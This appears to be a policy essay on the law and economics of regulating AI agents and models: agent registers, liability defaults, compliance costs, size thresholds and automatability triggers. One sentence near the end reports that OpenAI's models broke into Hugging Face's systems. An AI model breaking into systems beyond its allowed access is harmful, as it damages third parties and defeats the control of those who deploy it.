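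How the law treats a user's click to approve an action will influence what vendors build. If approval always shifted the blame to the user, vendors would have a reason to keep asking even when nobody reads the prompts. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, and a programmer on the hundredth prompt of the day fits that description well. If vendors always bore the losses that occurred under their own default settings, they would have a reason to improve the check on the agent's commands, but also to block useful actions or return to prompts. A middle course would hold the vendor responsible for the kinds of commands it says its check will stop, and the user for anything they explicitly ordered or allowed by a rule they set.

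### Finding the person behind an agent

In the shop's case, everybody knows whom to sue, but Hadfield is concerned with agents that deal with strangers. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, proposed testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an agent might order stock, hire a warehouse and sign contracts. If it then failed to pay the warehouse, the owner would have a contract with a piece of software and would not know who had started it.

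The law solved a similar problem for companies. A business has to register with the state and name a person or firm to accept legal papers at a fixed address. A creditor can look up that information without tracing the shareholders. Hadfield argues that highly autonomous AI agents need the same kind of public, durable identification.

On this argument, legislators first decide who is liable for what an agent does, which might be the user who deployed it or the developer of the model it runs on. The register then links each agent to that person or business, so that a claimant knows whom to sue. Without that link, the warehouse owner has a legal claim against somebody the owner can't find.

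Hadfield also thinks the law may eventually let agents sue and be sued in their own names, as corporations can. They would then need assets or insurance to pay claims, and a register to record what they own. If businesses had to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, as in Hadfield's scheme for models, officials could cut off a misbehaving agent by revoking its registration.

No country appears to require AI agents in general to register. Governments have so far worked on guidance and technical standards. Singapore published a voluntary framework in January 2026 that recommends giving agents identities tied to a responsible party. The US standards institute NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents the following month.

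Payment companies have moved faster, because they already have to know who is spending money. In 2025, Visa introduced a scheme in which approved shopping agents digitally sign their requests, so that merchants can tell them from other bots. Mastercard's scheme registers agents before they can pay. Hadfield objects that private schemes bind only their members. A merchant in Visa's network can use Visa's rules against an agent, but a photographer whose pictures the agent copied cannot.

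Existing accounts can identify the people behind some agents. Anthropic and OpenAI know who pays for each agent they host, and a court can order them to disclose it. This works if the victim can tell which company's agent did the damage. But when somebody runs an openly published model on their own computer, no vendor has an account to search.

Privacy is a serious objection to a public register. For decades, anyone who registered a website name had to supply a name, postal address and telephone number, which anyone could look up. Spammers and harassers used these details, and some owners gave false ones. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, registries hid most personal details. A register of agents would be more revealing, because people may use agents to book medical appointments or contact a lawyer, and a fixed identifier would let businesses link those activities. Vehicle registration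 offers a better model. The number plate is public, while the state keeps the owner's name and releases it for specific reasons. An agent could also use a different number with each business, and only the register could link them. The government would still hold a list of who uses which agents, and some people would object to that alone.

The cost of registration depends on what counts as one agent. A programmer might start 20 sessions a day, and each may launch several helpers. At $5 per registration, the sessions alone would cost $100 a day. If the programmer registered once and the software then issued identifiers automatically, the total fee would be $5. Agents that work only within their owner's files have no counterparties and could be exempt. Millions of individuals and small firms would still have to learn about the duty, which went badly with the American ownership reports.

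Registration would also do little to stop people who intend to cheat, since they could use a stolen identity or register an agent to a company with no money. The warehouse owner would then know where to send the legal papers, but nobody would be able to pay. This is why Hadfield's comparison with corporations extends to assets and insurance.

To settle a dispute between a user and a vendor, a court would need to know which mode the agent was in, who chose that mode, and whether a person or a classifier approved the command, as well as the name on a register. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

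## Who bears the burden, and what follows from it?

A register of AI agents could require every user to file, or it could require each vendor to file once for all its users. The register would hold much the same information either way, but vendor filing would shift the work from millions of people to a few companies. Legislators face a similar choice with every duty in AI law. Contract theory, accident law and research on bureaucracy each suggest a way to make it.

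### Making the informed party speak

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner set out the theory of penalty defaults in 1989. At the time, most scholars thought the law should fill gaps in a contract with the terms most parties would have chosen. Ayres and Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes pick a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party speaks up to change it.

Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill stopped when its crankshaft broke, and the carrier taking the shaft to the engineers delivered it late. The court refused the millers' claim for lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Under this default, a miller who would lose a lot from a delay has to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then charge more and take more care. If carriers owed full damages by default, that miller could keep quiet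 and pay the same price as everyone else.

The EU's presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk works in a similar way. The developer knows how good its model is, while the Commission may know only how much compute was used to train it. Suppose the systemic-risk duties cost a company €2 million a year, and preparing a case against the classification costs €200,000. A company that knows its model is mediocre might put its chance of success at 30%. Its expected saving in the first year is €600,000, so it sends the Commission its test results. A company with a very strong model might put the chance at 5%, for an expected saving of only €100,000, so it accepts the classification. The Commission can therefore learn from a company's silence as well as from test results, because the companies that stay silent are mostly those with strong models.

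The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the evidence cost €700,000 to prepare, neither company would send any. The contract scholars Schwartz and Scott doubt that drafters of default rules know enough about the parties' circumstances to set them well, and a regulator of a new industry knows even less. In 2006 the law professor Eric Posner argued that contract law contains no penalty defaults, and explained *Hadley* on other grounds. The method also yields no evidence from a developer that stops training just below the threshold, because that developer has no presumption to rebut.

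### The cheapest cost avoider

In a 1970 book on accident law, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". That party then has a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the harm. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that judges ask which side was better placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. A Cato Institute article applies this to cars, arguing that manufacturers should bear the costs of accidents because they can redesign the car and insure the remaining risk, while drivers and courts are poorly equipped to weigh the costs of safety against its benefits.

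New York City's hiring law makes the employer responsible for auditing a screening program. Suppose a vendor sells one program to 200 employers, and a flaw in it gives women lower scores. If each employer pays $20,000 for an audit, they spend $4 million in total and still can't repair the program. The vendor might find and fix the flaw for $500,000. On Calabresi's principle that the cost of a harm should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, the vendor should bear the cost of the flaw.

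But employers cause some of the unfairness. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above 70, while 20 of the men and 12 of the women score above 85. An employer that interviews everyone above 70 has an impact ratio of 0.9, while one that uses the same program with a cutoff of 85 has a ratio of 0.6. Only the employer chooses the cutoff. The EU's AI Act divides responsibility roughly this way. The provider of a high-risk system must test it and manage its risks, and the deployer must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. By the same reasoning, developers should have to look for authors' objections in one place, because it takes far more work for every author to track down every crawler.

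The cheapest cost avoider may be unable to pay damages, however. A two-person vendor could be the party best placed to fix its program and still go bankrupt after one lawsuit.

### Learning, complying and worrying

Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, studied what people go through when they deal with the state, often to claim benefits. They divide administrative burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and loss of autonomy.

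A five-person firm in the EU whose program reformats job applicants' CVs might think it qualifies for the AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Its staff might spend 40 hours learning what counts as a high-risk use and whether their program profiles people, then six hours on the register entry. They may also worry for years that an inspector will disagree. The simplified entry that legislators agreed on in 2026 reduces only the time spent filling in the register.

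Governments can take over some of this work. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), the Commission has opened a help desk for the Act and a website with an automated compliance checker. The Act also gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test products under official supervision. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes such checkers as a practical, economical response to small firms' lack of legal expertise. The checkers mainly reduce the work of learning what the law requires, and a firm that relies on a wrong answer is still responsible for the mistake.

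Herd and Moynihan cite an American experiment in which helping families complete the application for student aid raised college enrolment by 29%. They also favour having the state do the work itself. The US tax authority already has enough data to calculate the tax owed by an estimated 40% of taxpayers, who would then only have to confirm the figure. Intuit, which sells tax software, spent heavily to oppose this, including $13 million on federal lobbying. Firms that sell AI compliance services could develop a similar interest in complicated rules.

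Herd and Moynihan note in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (2025) that people with the fewest resources may struggle most with these burdens. Rich Americans, for example, vote more than poor Americans, but Moynihan points out in *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?* that the gap disappears among those who have registered.

### A fixed cost for a small firm and a large one

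Small companies also have fewer resources to comply with rules, and many of the costs don't shrink with the company. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk AI system into compliance would cost roughly $600,000, plus $100,000 a year. Over five years that is $1.1 million, or an average of $220,000 a year. The table applies this figure to two invented companies whose customers each pay $20,000 a year.

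| | Start-up | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100,000 |
| Annual revenue | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Compliance cost per year | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Share of revenue | 11% | 0.011% |
| Cost per customer | $2,200 | $2.20 |

If the start-up normally makes a 10% profit and can't raise its prices, the rule turns a profit of $200,000 into a loss of $20,000. Customers of the large company would hardly notice the difference.

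A small firm may also pay more for the same work. California's official estimate for a set of privacy risk assessments assumed 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. That rate is a blended wage for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, points out that many small businesses would have to hire a specialist instead. At $148 an hour, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

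The economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang used American records of employees' occupations to calculate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at both smaller and larger ones. Many rules exempt small firms, so the burden may be heaviest for companies that have just outgrown the exemptions.

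### What do AI rules cost?

Almost every figure for the cost of complying with AI rules is a forecast, often from someone with a stake in the result. Two of the most quoted EU figures date from 2021, when the AI Act was only a proposal. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats both, giving up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance and up to 17% on top of development costs. The €400,000 came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the proposal, and the 17% came from a study for the Commission. Researchers who had worked on that study replied that 17% was a theoretical maximum for a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work.

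For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) found that compliance costs would be small relative to the total investment in a model, even under the strictest requirements then under consideration. The Future Society advocates AI regulation and so may lean toward low estimates, but the size of the investment largely supports its conclusion, since $1 million of compliance work is 1% of a $100 million training run.

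In the United States, the Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 reporting rule for large models would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, which would cost about $33,500 at the hourly rate of $100.61 that California assumed for lawyers. Business groups called the estimate far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments firm told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

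Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tested the official figures by asking three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed in the first year.

| Rule | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, privacy risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
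| Commerce Department, large models | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart infers from chatbot estimates that officials systematically underestimate costs. The estimates are weak evidence, because the chatbots had no records of hours worked and their highest answer for the Commerce rule was four times the lowest. Rinehart also cites a better source, a 2018 GAO review of 200 official paperwork estimates. It found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours, so the official figures are unreliable in both directions.

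*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, June 2025) applied the same method to the bill that became the RAISE Act. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. That draft required regular outside audits, which the final law does not. Even 2,810 hours of a lawyer's time would cost about $283,000 at California's rate, or 0.06% of $500 million.

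Other estimates combine the cost of AI rules with that of other rules. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says small businesses in California will pay nearly $16,000 a year, a figure that includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements. The German AI Association (2026) measures the AI Act's burden by the savings the Commission expects from its whole digital package. Governments pay too. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* cites a state analysis estimating that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, could cost California's own agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

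Nobody appears to have published what developers have actually spent on complying with California's frontier law or the EU's duties for large models.

### Just above and just below the line

Many AI laws exempt small firms. A compute threshold at first did this indirectly, because training with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023 (O'Keefe and Frazier, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). As computing gets cheaper, companies with less money will reach the threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have addressed this by covering only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. New York's legislators first used a test based on compute costs, then replaced it with the $500 million revenue test (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026).

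A revenue threshold can make growth unprofitable. Suppose the duties above $500 million cost $2 million a year, and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. If its revenue grows from $499 million to $505 million, it earns another $1.2 million but pays $2 million for the duties. Its profit is higher than before only once revenue passes $509 million.

Companies respond to thresholds like these. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many firms with just under 50. American companies likewise merged with competitors more often once small deals no longer had to be reported.

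Frontier developers are less likely to stay small on purpose. A company whose revenue doubles every year would take less than two weeks to grow from $499 million to $509 million. A rival just below the threshold saves $2 million a year, about 0.4% of its revenue, which will rarely determine whether either company survives. Compute thresholds are easier to get around, because a developer can do more of its computation after training, when it doesn't count. *Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a rule but escapes its purpose, and identifies high compliance costs as one reason for it.

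Legislators can make size thresholds less abrupt by reducing duties in steps. New York already has a lighter tier for frontier developers with less revenue. Grant Thornton's *The EU Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's proposal to extend the AI Act's relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies too big to count as small firms but still much smaller than large enterprises.

The EU also sets lower maximum fines for small firms. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company faces a maximum of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company the maximum is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. This protects the start-up from ruin, but if the German estimate is anywhere near right, the maximum fine is much less than the cost of complying. Deterrence then depends mostly on the authorities'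 power to take the product off the market.

### Splitting the regulator's bill

Under the text published by the New York State Senate, each large frontier developer pays a "pro rata" share of all direct and indirect costs of running the state's oversight office. The section does not specify what the shares are proportional to, which matters most to the smallest developer.

Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and there are five developers, four with revenue of $25 billion each and one with $600 million. If they split the bill equally, each pays $1 million, which is 0.17% of the smallest company's revenue and 0.004% of each larger company's. If they split it by revenue, the smallest pays about $30,000 and the others about $1.24 million each. Splitting by revenue would also remove most of the jump in costs at $500 million in revenue.

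Sharing the bill gives developers a reason to report competitors that haven't registered. With equal shares, a sixth developer would cut the payment for each of the other five from $1 million to about $833,000. Taxpayers pay nothing for the office as long as the companies pay their assessments.

### Does registration protect the largest firms?

Critics of early AI regulation claim that duties like these shield large companies from competition and that modest paperwork grows into a licence. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation that favours waiting before regulating, argues that the fixed costs of legal review and documentation are barriers to entry because smaller firms cannot easily absorb them. Costs rise when jurisdictions differ. A company that sells hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California has to track three sets of definitions. Large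 companies sometimes ask for regulation themselves, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did in 2023 when he urged the US Senate to require licences for powerful models.

O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study that found that the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began. The websites dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, which made the market 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers. But complying with the GDPR costs far more than filing a form, because the law changes how companies may use data.

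The argument that compliance burdens entrench incumbents is weak for a register of frontier developers, because a disclosure statement won't deter a newcomer that can pay for 10²⁶ operations. The argument is much stronger for the EU's high-risk rules, which apply to start-ups selling ordinary business software.

The fear that registration will turn into licensing has some support in China, where filing for generative AI became approval in practice, and in the American government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Officials can also use a list to decide whom to pressure. But older registration duties mostly did not become licences. American copyright renewal, Europe's data-processing notices and ownership reports for domestic American companies all ended without doing so. The powers a law gives officials over entries are a better sign of danger than the existence of a list. New York's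 office has no procedure for rejecting a disclosure statement, whereas Hadfield's proposed registry would let officials suspend a model.

Defenders of registration reply that exempting developers doesn't eliminate the cost of finding out about AI. A government that employed ten analysts at $150,000 each to estimate what a dozen companies are training would spend $1.5 million a year, while the companies could report the real figures for a fraction of that. Developers can provide the information far more cheaply than anyone else. If nobody collects it, the public bears the risk, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

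The two sides are closer on reporting than their language suggests. ICLE's example of regulatory patience is American space tourism, where Congress has barred most passenger safety rules since 2004 so that regulators could first learn from experience. But operators needed a licence to launch and had to disclose their safety records to passengers, and the Federal Aviation Administration investigated accidents. The agency could wait to regulate because it knew about every launch. Guha and colleagues are also wary of heavy regulation, and recall the 2010 panic over amateur biologists engineering viruses, which proved mostly unfounded. Yet they recommend reporting harmful incidents so that the government knows more about emerging risks.

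### Could AI do the paperwork?

O'Keefe and Frazier, whose paper the Institute for Law & AI published in January 2026, say they are on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, but they agree that AI will make compliance cheaper. AI agents could test other models for dangerous abilities, draft transparency reports, watch for incidents, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. If so, the $220,000 a year in the start-up example might fall substantially, and the saving would matter most to small firms.

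Some costs would remain, because an AI agent can't guard a data centre and some tests need people to probe a model in person. If a law made developers wait six months before publishing a model's weights, no software could shorten the wait. The law professor Paul Ohm expects compliance costs to fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of them to remain. A cheaper audit would also be just as embarrassing to publish, and some New York employers kept their bias audits private to avoid that exposure.

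Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a law into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of models that would substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Testing a model for this now requires expensive human experts. The law would take effect one month after the commerce secretary determined that an automated test existed, was available to all regulated firms for no more than $10,000 per model, and was wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction. A trigger would cap the cost for every firm, whereas thresholds exempt poor firms without limiting what the others pay.

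When few models are dangerous, a test with a 1% error rate can flag more harmless models than dangerous ones. If developers tested 1,000 models and two were dangerous, the test would probably catch both but would also flag about ten harmless ones. People would still have to examine all the flagged models, which is why the sketch requires a summary for human review. O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that a malicious developer could use the test to train a more dangerous model, and that the trigger might come too late if models develop dangerous abilities before there are tools to detect them.

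The law in their sketch does not take effect until the commerce secretary acts, so an official who is busy, doubtful or under pressure from industry can block it by doing nothing. Legislators could reverse this default by having the law take effect on a fixed date unless the secretary found, and explained publicly, that no adequate test yet existed.
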